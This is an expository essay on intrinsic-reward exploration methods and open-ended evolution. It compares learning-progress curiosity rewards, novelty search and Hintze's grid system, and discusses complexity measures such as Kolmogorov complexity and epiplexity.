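MountainCar is a control problem in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Hou and colleagues removed the usual rewards, put three new ones at random positions, and divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins. In the noisy version, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and produced a random observation. The table shows the percentage of bins visited, averaged over five runs. (EME is another distance-based method, which rewards large differences between one state and the next.)

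| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6% |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9% |
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agent | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but four methods covered more than LPM without noise. Ensemble disagreement led LPM by nearly 15 points without noise and trailed it by 6 with noise. Hou and colleagues report a margin of 14.6 points either way for LPM's result with noise, so its lead over the ensemble could easily be chance. LPM's drop was small partly because it started lower. Ensemble disagreement would be a good choice for someone who expected little noise and had the resources to train several models.

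In the Atari experiments, the agents received the game's own score as well as the intrinsic reward. Hou and colleagues used three games, each in its normal form and in a noisy version where idle actions brought up random photographs. LPM scored highest in four of the six cases. Compared with the normal versions, its score in the noisy ones fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME scored highest in the normal version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero in the noisy one.

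They also tested LPM on Montezuma's Revenge, without added noise. LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least twice as many. As a measure of progress should, LPM's intrinsic reward fell as the agent exhausted the rooms it knew and jumped when the agent entered a new region, even after a long decline.

### What the theorems prove

Hou and colleagues also relate LPM's reward to information gain, which measures how far new data shift the learner's beliefs about the right settings for its model. Under certain assumptions about the noise, they prove that

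rⁱ ≥ IG / c

where IG is the information gain and c is a positive constant. They also prove that, if different errors imply different likelihoods, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

The paper describes the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that a larger reward goes with a larger gain. This doesn't follow from a lower bound. With c = 1, one experience could have an information gain of 1 and a reward of 5, and another a gain of 2 and a reward of 3. Both satisfy the theorem, yet the agent would prefer the less informative experience. The theorem does support the claim that matters most for the noisy television, that an agent with nothing left to learn gets no reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will rank two learnable things correctly.

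Hou and colleagues offer a second theorem to explain why LPM needs the error model, when the agent could simply save the previous version of f and run both versions on the new observation. They argue that this comparison can produce a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. Their proof relies on an old model that fits the data better than the new one. But they also say that in practice they choose the new model to fit the data as well as possible, so the problem can arise only when training falls short of the best fit. In the television pixel example above, saving the old model would even give a steadier reward, because both versions predict 0.5 and their errors cancel exactly on every frame.

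### Curiosity-Critic

LPM and the one-step formula both look only at the latest transition. A network that trains on something new can get worse at what it learned earlier, and neither reward counts that loss. Bhaskara and Wang therefore start from the improvement over everything the agent has experienced so far:

rₜ = Σ [eₛ(θₜ) − eₛ(θₜ₊₁)], summed over all past steps s ≤ t

where eₛ is the error on the transition at step s. Computing this directly would be very slow, since the agent would have to test its model on its whole history after every update. A run of 35,000 steps would need more than 600 million such tests.

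The sum simplifies if the agent values later rewards as much as immediate ones. Suppose the error on one transition is 8 when the agent visits it, and 5, 3 and 2 after the next three updates. The transition contributes 8 − 5, then 5 − 3, then 3 − 2 to successive rewards. The intermediate values cancel and leave 8 − 2 = 6. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The same thing happens for every transition, so the total over the run equals the sum of

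eₜ(θₜ) − eₜ(θ_end)

with one such term for each step. Each step's reward is now the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

The agent doesn't know that final error, so Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the average error that a fully trained model would still make, which they call the error baseline. The baseline is zero for a door that always reveals the same room and equals the size of the noise for static. Setting it to zero everywhere turns the formula back into plain surprise, and setting it to the error measured right after a single update gives one-step progress.

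A small network called the critic learns to estimate the baseline. After each update to the model, the critic trains on the error the model still makes on the same transition. The critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is usually easier than predicting it. If its estimate for some patch of static is too low, the agent keeps getting a reward there and keeps returning, which gives the critic more data to correct the estimate.

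The cancellation is exact, but replacing the final error with a fixed baseline changes what the reward measures. The original sum rewarded the agent for a visit that improved its predictions elsewhere. In the final formula, the reward for a visit depends only on the error at that spot and the estimated noise there. Curiosity-Critic is therefore similar to the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, which also subtracts a learned estimate of the noise from the error. Bhaskara and Wang did not include that method in their comparison.

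Bhaskara and Wang tested Curiosity-Critic on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels, and neighbouring patterns were shifted copies of each other. Each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started just inside the right half and moved one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. They then measured how well its model predicted the patterns in the left half. Guessing grey for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07. The table gives averages over five runs, with the share of time the agent spent in the learnable left half late in training.

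| Reward | Final error | Late steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
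| Oracle that knows the true noise | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The neural critic came close to the oracle. Its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the truth by step 400, and the model's error fell below 3.0 by step 13,400, compared with step 21,700 for the best method without a critic. Rewarding one-step progress did worse than random movement. This fits the calculation for a single pixel, in which the agent keeps getting rewards for memorising frames it will never see again. The one-step version leaves out the confidence module, so its failure is weak evidence about Schmidhuber's original formula.

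The last two columns don't match very well. The lookup-table critic spent less than a third of its late steps in the learnable half and still had one of the lowest errors, while the agent rewarded for visit counts spent well over half its late steps there and learned little. Bhaskara and Wang blame that agent's poor learning on time spent with the noise, but the agent that moved at random spent more time with the noise and did far better, so the share of time must be only part of the explanation.

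Random movement is also unusually effective on an open grid, where an agent soon wanders into the learnable half by chance. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge this, and add that they have not yet tested the method on anything as complicated as an Atari game. The patterns in the left half were shifted copies of one random pattern, so they were worth learning only because the agent could learn them. Learning progress measures where an agent can improve its predictions, not whether the improvement is meaningful, so an agent could make plenty of progress by memorising a telephone directory.

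### Too hard or random?

An agent can fail to make progress because there is nothing to learn or because the task is still too difficult, and its errors stay level in both cases. For example, the warehouse robot from the previous section watches a second robot carry out a plan it doesn't understand, so at first it will get no better at predicting where the second robot goes next. It might begin to see the pattern if it learned how the warehouse handles orders, but by then an agent rewarded for progress would have stopped watching.

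Slow progress causes a milder version of the same problem. Under LPM, an error that shrinks by 1% with each update earns a reward of 0.01. On the 64 by 64 screen of random greys, the reward for static fluctuates by about 0.014 around zero. The agent could tell slow progress from static by averaging the rewards over many visits, but only if it stays long enough to make those visits.

Schmidhuber did not regard all of this as a defect, because he wanted an agent that learned the easy things first and left the hard ones for later. Bhaskara and Wang make a similar argument about their baseline. A real network has limited capacity, so its final error includes both noise and regularities that it can't learn. Subtracting both directs the agent towards what it can learn, which they consider an efficient use of its capacity.

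Leaving a task when learning progress stops works well for an agent that will never be able to learn it, but an agent that could learn it later has to come back. Schmidhuber's later paper *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006) describes curious learners as losing interest in things "predicted to remain unpredictable despite some effort". Whether the warehouse robot gives up too early depends on how much effort it makes first.

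LPM and Curiosity-Critic would probably differ in how easily they let the agent return. Suppose the robot has learned about orders elsewhere and happens to see the second robot again. It now predicts better than before, so if g still gives the old, larger error, LPM's reward is positive and draws the robot back. Curiosity-Critic instead subtracts an estimate of the future error from the current error. If the critic's estimate is still the old one, the current error is now below it and the reward is negative. Bhaskara and Wang set negative rewards to zero, so the robot gets nothing for its improvement. More visits would correct the critic's estimate, but the reward no longer encourages them.

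The agent on the grid chose a random move 30% of the time, which eventually brought it back to most places. In a large building, it might never return to the same spot. The grid also had no cells that were too hard at first but learnable later, so the experiment could not show whether the agent would have given up on them.

### What people do

Hou and colleagues took inspiration from an experiment on people. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 participants play an online game with four families of monsters. In each round, a participant saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. The monster's appearance determined the answer in three families, by rules of increasing difficulty, while the answer in the fourth was random. After 15 compulsory rounds with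 each family, participants played 250 rounds in which they chose the family themselves.

The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as possible and to expect a test. This group spent the most time on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. It took up 36.9% of their rounds, compared with 25% under an even split. The other 186 participants, who could simply play, spent only 23.4% of their rounds on it and preferred the easiest family. The first group's choice was partly reasonable, because they guessed worst on the random family and it makes sense to work on your weakest subject before a test.

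Participants who expected a test still learned more overall. In that group, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the other group. People who chose tasks of intermediate difficulty did best.

Ten and colleagues then fitted mathematical models to the individual choices. The best models included both learning progress and the current rate of correct answers, which people used to avoid tasks that were too easy. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to progress steers people away from unlearnable tasks. The models support the claim that progress influences choices, but the time the first group spent on the random family shows that this influence can be too weak to keep people away.

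Young children seem to respond to progress too. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, asked 102 four-year-olds to guess where cartoon characters were hiding on a touchscreen, and let them switch characters at any time. The children tended to choose characters that were newer to them and that offered more progress, and those who cared more about progress learned better. The hiding places followed noisy but predictable patterns, so the study didn't test whether children would stop choosing a character whose hiding places were completely random.

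In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an environment much closer to a noisy television. Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by choosing one of three disks below each picture. A chain of six pictures led to a prize, and wrong choices led to two traps near the start. At the fourth picture in the chain, one disk led to a picture chosen at random from 50 others. At each of those 50, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the chain.

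Participants had to reach a prize five times, and they knew there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The researchers arranged the network so that, in practice, each participant would keep finding the same one. The 57 participants in the analysis therefore had different incentives to keep searching. Those who had found the 2-franc prize could hope for a better one, while those who had found the 4-franc prize could not.

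People offered the smaller prizes searched longer and spent more time among the random pictures, but even some of those offered the largest prize returned to those pictures. In the 2-franc group, searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. This wasn't because people were lost, since 30 of the 57 participants could afterwards draw the complete route to the prize from memory.

An agent that seeks information gain would eventually have stopped seeking out the random pictures, because it would have learned that the jumps follow no pattern. Modirshanechi and colleagues compared models and found that novelty explained people's choices better than information gain or surprise did. Novelty here means how rarely a person has seen a picture. With 50 pictures appearing at random, each one stays fairly rare for a long time.

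The 2-franc group's persistence is weaker evidence of a trap than it looks, because a better prize existed and, as far as they knew, it could have been among the 50 pictures. The visits by people who already had 4 francs are harder to explain that way, since no prize was worth more.

The two sets of experiments need not contradict each other. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards in many kinds of environment. With few exceptions, seeking information gain was best for discovering every state and for building an accurate model, while seeking novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. A combination of the two came close to the best result on all three measures in every class of environment. Visiting states evenly matters in a world that changes, because an agent that never returns to a place will miss whatever appears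 there later. People who kept going back to the random pictures may have been following a habit that is useful elsewhere, although a simulation can't establish that this is why they have it.

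## Evolution that rewards difference, in an open maze and on an open grid

The curious agents described so far need a model whose predictions can fail or improve. An evolutionary algorithm can reward novelty without such a model, by comparing what each individual does with what others have done. The best-known method of this kind is novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested on robots in a simulated maze. It found the goal in 39 of 40 runs in a closed maze, but in only 5 of 100 after they removed two of the outer walls. In 2019, Arend Hintze published a system that rewarded agents for walking where few others walked. Its measures of complexity and diversity kept growing, although the agents only ever walked. Redundant variation, much more than noise, caused the trouble in both systems.

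### Distance from what others have done

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as neural networks that steer a robot. It tests each one, copies the best with small random changes (mutations), and repeats this many times. Normally a fitness function ranks the candidates by how close they come to the objective. Lehman and Stanley object that this can lead the search away from the objective. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer has to push both fingers further in to get free, but a fitness function that rewarded pulling them apart would penalise this.

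Novelty search ignores the objective. The designer chooses some features that describe what an individual did, and all possible combinations of their values make up the *behaviour space*. In the basic maze experiment, a robot's behaviour was simply its position at the end of the run. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

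where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the squared distance between end points. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours ended 1, 2 and 3 units away scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One whose nearest neighbours ended 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. The second robot is far more likely to reproduce, even if it ended further from the goal.

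The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, which stores behaviours that scored above a threshold when they first appeared. Without the archive, a population could drift from one corner of the maze to another and back, because the first corner would count as new once the population had left it. The archive doesn't have to be complete. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the latest 250 entries, the robots still solved the harder of two mazes in all 40 runs. The average number of tests rose from 35,109 to 38,324, but the difference was not significant.

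This may lead to useful behaviour because simple behaviours run out. A two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of ways. Once the archive contains most of them, a robot has to stay upright for a step or two to score well, and later robots have to walk. Lehman and Stanley tested this in a physics simulation, recording each robot's position once a second for 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the algorithm rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, twice as far as the best robot evolved for distance.

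The order in which behaviours appear also matters. Lehman and Stanley evolved their networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. Complicated and chaotic behaviours need larger networks, so simple behaviours tend to appear first.

### The maze without two of its walls

The maze robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed roughly where the goal was. Some dead ends came close to the goal, so a robot that tried to get nearer at every stage would end up in one of them. In the hard maze, the way out led through places much further from the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with different rewards and allowed up to 250,000 tests per run. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

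| Maze | Reward for novelty | Reward for closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, closed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard, closed | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard closed maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than picking parents at random, while novelty search almost always succeeded. Without the two walls, novelty search almost always failed. It succeeded five times and rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded twice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

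Inside a closed maze, a robot that bumps into walls keeps ending up in the same few places. To reach a new place, it has to get better at steering, so the easiest way to be different is also a way to improve. If the maze has a gap in its outer wall, the robot can reach new places by leaving through it and heading off at a slightly different angle.

Some made-up dimensions show how unequal the two options are. Suppose the maze measures 200 by 200 units and end points count as clearly different if they are 5 units apart. The maze then holds about 1,600 different end points. If a robot can also travel up to 1,000 units into a half-circle of open ground, it can reach about 63,000 more. The novelty score widens the gap further because it squares the distances. A robot that ends 50 units from its neighbours on open ground scores a hundred times as much as one that gets 5 units further along a corridor.

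Walls only delay the problem. Lehman and Stanley point out that the search could continue long after a robot has reached the goal, producing new networks that end their runs at slightly different coordinates. Each of these could count as a new skill, since no earlier robot had reached that exact point. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find the result "underwhelming", and they leave the gap between complex and interesting functions to future research. Novelty search was useful in the closed maze because somebody had placed a goal there and could stop the search when a robot reached it.

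### What the behaviour space includes

The size of the behaviour space can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment in the hard closed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run, which gave 400 numbers instead of two. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10^400 possible behaviours, and the algorithm could have just kept finding new ways to wander. It still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed.

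They credit NEAT for this, since erratic routes generally need larger networks. The walls must have helped too. A robot that can't avoid walls can vary its route only a little, however often the designer records its position. In the open maze, an enormous number of variations were easy to produce, even though each behaviour was described by just two numbers. The search wanders when new behaviours are plentiful and easy to produce, and a large behaviour space makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

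Irrelevant features can do the same damage inside a closed maze. A robot might have twenty dials on its back that it can turn to any setting, and a designer might include them in the description of its behaviour, where every feature runs from 0 to 1. If two robots set their dials at random, each dial adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance between them, or about 3.3 in total. Being at opposite corners of the maze adds only 2. Robots could therefore score higher for novelty by turning dials than by crossing the maze.

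Lehman and Stanley therefore advise treating behaviours as identical if they differ only in ways unrelated to the objective. Their basic description does this by recording only the end point of the route.

Novelty search can also work when the description of behaviour leaves out a surprising amount of detail. The researchers laid grids over the maze and treated all end points in the same square as one behaviour. Only the two coarsest of 24 grids made much difference. The worst, a four-by-four grid, distinguished just 16 behaviours and tripled the number of tests needed, but it was still far better than rewarding closeness to the goal.

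But when they described each robot by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This measure merged places that the search needed to distinguish, because it treated all points on a circle around the goal as the same behaviour. A robot on the right route could look identical to one stuck in a dead end on the other side. The four-by-four grid also discarded detail, but it kept distant places separate.

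The designer therefore has to know something about the task before choosing the features. This is easy in a maze, where position clearly matters and dials don't. Lehman and Stanley expect it to be harder in tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like walls or gravity limits what a network can do.

### Minimal criteria

When a task has no walls, a designer can add a rule that serves a similar purpose. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from natural evolution, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce for their lineages to continue. In *minimal criteria novelty search*, an individual is scored on its novelty only if it meets some basic requirement, and otherwise it scores zero.

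For the open maze, the requirement could be that a robot ends its run inside the maze. In the example with invented dimensions, this would make the 63,000 end points outside worthless and leave the 1,600 inside. In two maze experiments that Lehman and Stanley published in 2010, minimal criteria novelty search evolved solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a search for the goal.

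The improvement depends on the designer already knowing that the ground outside the maze is worthless. If the only route to the goal led out through one gap and back in through another, requiring robots to stay inside would give a score of zero to every robot that had completed half the detour, and the algorithm would have to find the whole detour in a single step.

The search also needs a first individual that meets the requirement, which the experimenter must either supply or wait for. Until one appears, every individual scores zero and selection is random. A stricter requirement makes the wait longer, and one as strict as "reach the goal" would bring back the original problem of finding the goal without guidance.

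Even a well-chosen requirement doesn't prevent redundant variation among the individuals that meet it. A robot that must stay inside the maze can do so and still end almost exactly where an earlier one did. This matters less if the requirement can change as the population does. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes together with the agents that navigate them, and a single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes. They regard this as a step towards genuinely open-ended algorithms. Their method no longer relies on a single fixed maze, which ran out of interesting behaviour in the earlier experiments. But many of the evolved mazes could differ only in layout, so variety alone doesn't establish that the later ones teach an agent anything new.

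### Hintze's grid

Hintze's 2019 system has even less in it than the open maze. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) describes it as a population of agents moving on a grid of squares. Each agent starts in the centre and follows the route in its genome, which is a sequence of the symbols left, right and forward. The agents have no sensors and never interact directly. They influence each other only through the fitness function, which gives an agent points for each square it crosses, but fewer points the more other agents cross the same square.

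Suppose each square is worth one point, divided equally among the agents that cross it, and 100 agents all walk the same 20 squares. Each agent gets 20/100, or 0.2 points. A mutant then leaves the route halfway and crosses ten squares that no other agent uses. It gets 0.1 points for the first half and 10 for the second, for a total about fifty times that of the others. Its descendants multiply and crowd the new route, which lowers the reward for each until another detour scores higher.

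This rewards difference much as novelty search does, but without an archive. An agent competes only with the current population, so a route earns the full reward again once no agent takes it. In practice the population would rarely need to repeat itself, because the number of possible genomes triples with every added symbol. There are 59,049 genomes of ten symbols and 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, of twenty. A computer that tested a million genomes a second would need under an hour to test every twenty-symbol genome and about 385,000 years to test every forty-symbol genome.

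Hintze measured complexity by compressing the genomes with zlib, a program that shortens files by exploiting repetition, and recording the compressed size. That size is a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. He measured diversity by taking one random genome from each of several separate runs and averaging the edit distances between them. Edit distance is the smallest number of symbols that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. According to Taylor, both measures increased exponentially over the generations.

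Neither measure depends on what an agent can do. A genome made of "forward" repeated 1,000 times sends its agent across 1,000 different squares and compresses to about 20 bytes. A typical random genome of the same length sends its agent back and forth over many of the same squares, yet no program can compress it below about 198 bytes. Edit distance has a similar weakness. Two unrelated random genomes differ in roughly the same share of their symbols at any length, so doubling their length doubles the distance between them. Both measures would therefore keep rising even if evolution only added random symbols.

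Evolution on the grid probably favoured longer genomes, because a longer route can cross more squares and collect more points. The genomes must have grown in any case, because their compressed size kept increasing. That could not have continued at a fixed length, since a string of n symbols from a three-letter alphabet contains at most 1.58n bits of information.

Hintze argued that his system met every requirement for open-ended evolution that several earlier publications had proposed. These include a practically unlimited supply of possible genomes and a fitness landscape that keeps changing as the population evolves. The claim is understandable, since genomes on the grid can grow and routes lose their value as agents crowd them. Taylor, whose 2015 paper was one of those publications, disputes the claim because he thinks Hintze misinterpreted some of the paper's requirements. He doesn't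 say which, and he treats the point as incidental to his main criticism.

Hintze did not claim that the grid was a digital biosphere. Taylor reports that Hintze found the agents' behaviour underwhelming and took this as evidence that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity. With better definitions, Hintze thought, open-endedness might follow naturally from systems like his. He saw little point in pursuing open-endedness for its own sake, because what excited him about evolution was the complexity of its solutions.

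In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, the introduction to the journal issue that contained Hintze's paper, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) call the grid's diversity trivial because the different agents are "statistically very much the same". They conclude that the field needs a way to say which new things are interesting enough to count, and concede that their own definition of open-ended evolution relies on the word "interesting", which is vague and subjective. Taylor and Stanley are among the seven authors, so this is not independent support for their view.

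### Exploring a space and enlarging it

Taylor agrees that precise definitions of complexity and diversity would be useful, but disagrees that they could replace the study of open-endedness. His example is Tierra, an earlier artificial world in which self-copying programs competed for a computer's resources. Tierra produced complex and diverse programs early on, including parasites, but after a while no further significant innovations appeared. A researcher who wanted only complex programs could have been satisfied, but a better measure of complexity wouldn't necessarily explain why the innovation stopped.

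To explain what is wrong with the grid, he uses a classification of novelty. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf and colleagues, 2016) begins with a rough definition of open-endedness as the continuous production of novelty or complexity. Hintze's grid would easily meet this definition. The paper then defines levels of novelty by how far an observer has to revise a description of the system. *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems* (Taylor, 2018) builds on this and calls the levels exploratory, expansive and transformational.

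The cutlery drawer can illustrate all three. Suppose the observer's model describes the drawer as ten pieces in ten places. *Exploratory novelty*, such as a new arrangement of the same pieces, fits the existing model. *Expansive novelty*, such as an added corkscrew, requires a change to the model. *Transformational novelty* requires a new concept. If the drawer gets an owner who trades pieces with the neighbours, the observer can't describe the owner or the trades in terms of pieces and places alone.

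Banzhaf and colleagues' stricter definition of open-endedness requires more than exploratory novelty. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains that a system that keeps producing variations is only exploring a space that already existed, and that it must keep changing that space to be open-ended. This standard is very demanding because each enlargement soon becomes part of the model. After the first corkscrew, new arrangements that include it are exploratory again, so the system must keep enlarging the space indefinitely.

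In these terms, Hintze's grid has only exploratory novelty. Taylor traces this to how little of the system can evolve. He divides evolution into three processes: an agent's genome generates its body or behaviour, something evaluates the result, and the agent reproduces with variation. Hintze fixed the first and third in the program. Evaluation changes slightly, because a square's value depends on how many agents cross it, but the formula for that value never changes.

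The genes also have fixed meanings. "Left" always means a move to the left, and the grid has no physical laws through which a combination of moves could have an unexpected effect. Taylor contrasts this with the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 and with agents that Bowen Baker and colleagues trained in 2019, which learned to use tools. Both were in simulated physical worlds. There, a gene that lengthens a limb might help a creature swim, trip it up or let it push another creature aside, depending on the rest of its body and its surroundings. New functions can therefore appear that nobody listed in advance. An agent on the grid might find a route that no agent has taken, but it could not discover a tool because the grid contains nothing to pick up.

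This is a better explanation for the grid's dullness than a lack of good definitions. A more precise measure of complexity might have scored the routes low, but the agents would still have had nothing else to do.

The classification still depends on which model the observer chooses. *Open-Ended Evolution*, Taylor et al.'s report on a 2015 workshop, records one speaker's point that novelty exists only relative to a particular model. Under a sufficiently general model, almost anything can count as exploratory. The description "every body that these building blocks and physical laws allow" already includes all of Sims's creatures, just as "every string of three symbols" includes all of Hintze's agents. Conversely, an observer whose model of the grid covers only routes of up to twenty squares would have to revise it when an agent walked twenty-one.

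In Hintze's case, few observers would choose such a narrow model, because one short rule describes every possible agent. Sims's world is harder to judge. Its rules determine what is possible, but an observer can't tell from them which bodies will swim, so a model that includes every creature may still not help predict what they can do.

### Shadow runs and surviving lineages

Artificial-life researchers had statistical filters for trivial variation well before Hintze built his grid. In any evolving population, mutation keeps producing new genomes, most of which soon disappear. A count of new genomes would keep rising even if none were useful, so the filters try to remove whatever mutation and luck alone can produce.

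One filter compares the real run with a neutral *shadow run*, which has the same population size and mutation rate, but whose parents are chosen at random instead of by fitness. Novelty in the shadow arises without selection, so researchers subtract it from the novelty in the real run. In a refined version, they reset the shadow at intervals to match the real population, so that the two stay similar enough to compare.

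Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues used such comparisons in the 1990s in a set of measures called evolutionary activity statistics, which record how long each component of the population, such as a gene, persists. A gene that lasts much longer than it would in a shadow run probably lasts because it is useful. Lehman and Stanley note that several artificial worlds, including one called Geb, passed a test that Bedau and Packard helped develop. But none of these worlds seemed to reach the diversity or complexity of nature.

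Whether the shadow comparison would have rejected Hintze's grid depends on what the researchers counted as a component:

- If they counted the symbols left, right and forward, they would find three at the start and three at the end, and reject the system. But this standard would also reject life on Earth, which has used the same four DNA bases for billions of years.
- If they counted whole genomes, the result could go either way. Every mutant is a new component, but a successful genome soon has many copies, which crowd its route and reduce its reward. It might last no longer than a genome in the shadow run.
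- If they used Hintze's own measures, the grid would probably pass. Selection favours routes that cross more squares, so genomes should become longer than in the shadow run, and both compressed size and edit distance increase with length.

The growth in the last case would be adaptive, since agents with longer, emptier routes have more offspring. A shadow run can show that selection caused the growth, but not that the growth is worth anything. More generally, Packard and colleagues point out that researchers can only gather statistics about kinds of things they specified beforehand. A new kind of thing, which is what Taylor wants to find, may not appear in the statistics at all.

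The choice of component is still a practical issue. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied evolutionary activity statistics to ToLSim, an artificial-life program that Sinapayen created. They had to choose what to count as components, and they chose the agents' genes. With that choice, total activity could grow without bound, although the system passed the tests only in part. A different choice might have led to a different verdict.

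The other filter counts an individual only if it still has living descendants after a set number of generations. This removes mutants that appear once and die out. It needs no second run because the computer can record the whole family tree.

The grid would almost certainly pass this filter. As long as the population survives, each living agent has an ancestor in every earlier generation, so some lineages persist. If selection keeps lengthening the genomes, these lineages will keep producing genomes that are longer than the earlier ones and therefore different from them. The filter would remove thousands of failed routes but leave a steady supply of successful ones that are just as trivial.

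Some lineages would persist even in a population without selection. In a population of 1,000 agents where each agent's parent is drawn at random from the previous generation, about 160 of the original agents still have living descendants after ten generations, and about 90 do after twenty. The descendants' genomes will have mutated, so an observer who relied on persistence alone would keep finding new survivors with new genomes. The observer could use a shadow run to discover that chance had produced them. On Hintze's grid, however, the longer genomes would probably pass both filters, because the agents that had them outcompeted the others and left descendants.

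## Compression and epiplexity as measures of structure

On Hintze's grid, adding random symbols to the genomes was enough to raise their compressed size. Compressed size approximates Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for random strings, so a better compression program would not have solved this. Theorists have therefore tried to measure only the structured part of a description. The older measures are uncomputable, but a newer one, epiplexity, can be estimated from the training of a neural network. It handles noise convincingly, but whether it filters out redundant variation depends on what the learner has already learned.

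### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, the length of its shortest program, is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal computer, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity, since the program needs only the number 1,000 and an instruction to print that many zeros. Switching programming languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length.

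A sequence of a thousand coin tosses nearly always has close to the maximum complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs of n − c bits or fewer, so the chance that a random string has a description at least c bits shorter than itself is below 1 in 2ᶜ. For a frame of the random screen, which has 4,096 black or white pixels, the chance of saving even 20 bits is less than one in a million.

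No general method can compute K. A compression program gives only an upper bound, because a better program might find a pattern that it missed. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that provable lower bounds are limited too. Every formal system has some constant L such that nobody can prove, within the system, that the complexity of a specific string exceeds L, even though the complexity of nearly all strings does exceed L. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand in typical cases.

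### A program that lists every string

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) shows that it takes little to make this kind of complexity grow. The paper treats an evolving system as a computable rule that turns a starting state into an endless sequence of later states. By its first definition, the system is open-ended with respect to a complexity measure if, for every time t, the state at some other time is more complex than the state at t.

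They then prove that, under any measure in a class that includes Kolmogorov complexity, a computable system meets the definition if and only if it produces infinitely many different states. This is because only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given level. For example, there are 2,047 programs of up to ten bits, so a system that has produced 2,048 different outputs must have produced one with a complexity above ten. A trivial program that lists all strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on) therefore counts as open-ended.

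Another inequality in the paper explains where the growth comes from. The complexity of the state at time t is at most

K(rule) + K(starting state) + K(t) + a constant

For the listing program, the first two terms never change, so all the growth comes from t. After a million steps, writing down t takes about 20 bits plus a small overhead. The complexity added by then does little more than record how long the program has been running. The same bound holds for a simulated evolution whose random numbers come from a generator with a short seed, even if it produces something remarkable. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor way to tell the simulation from the listing program.

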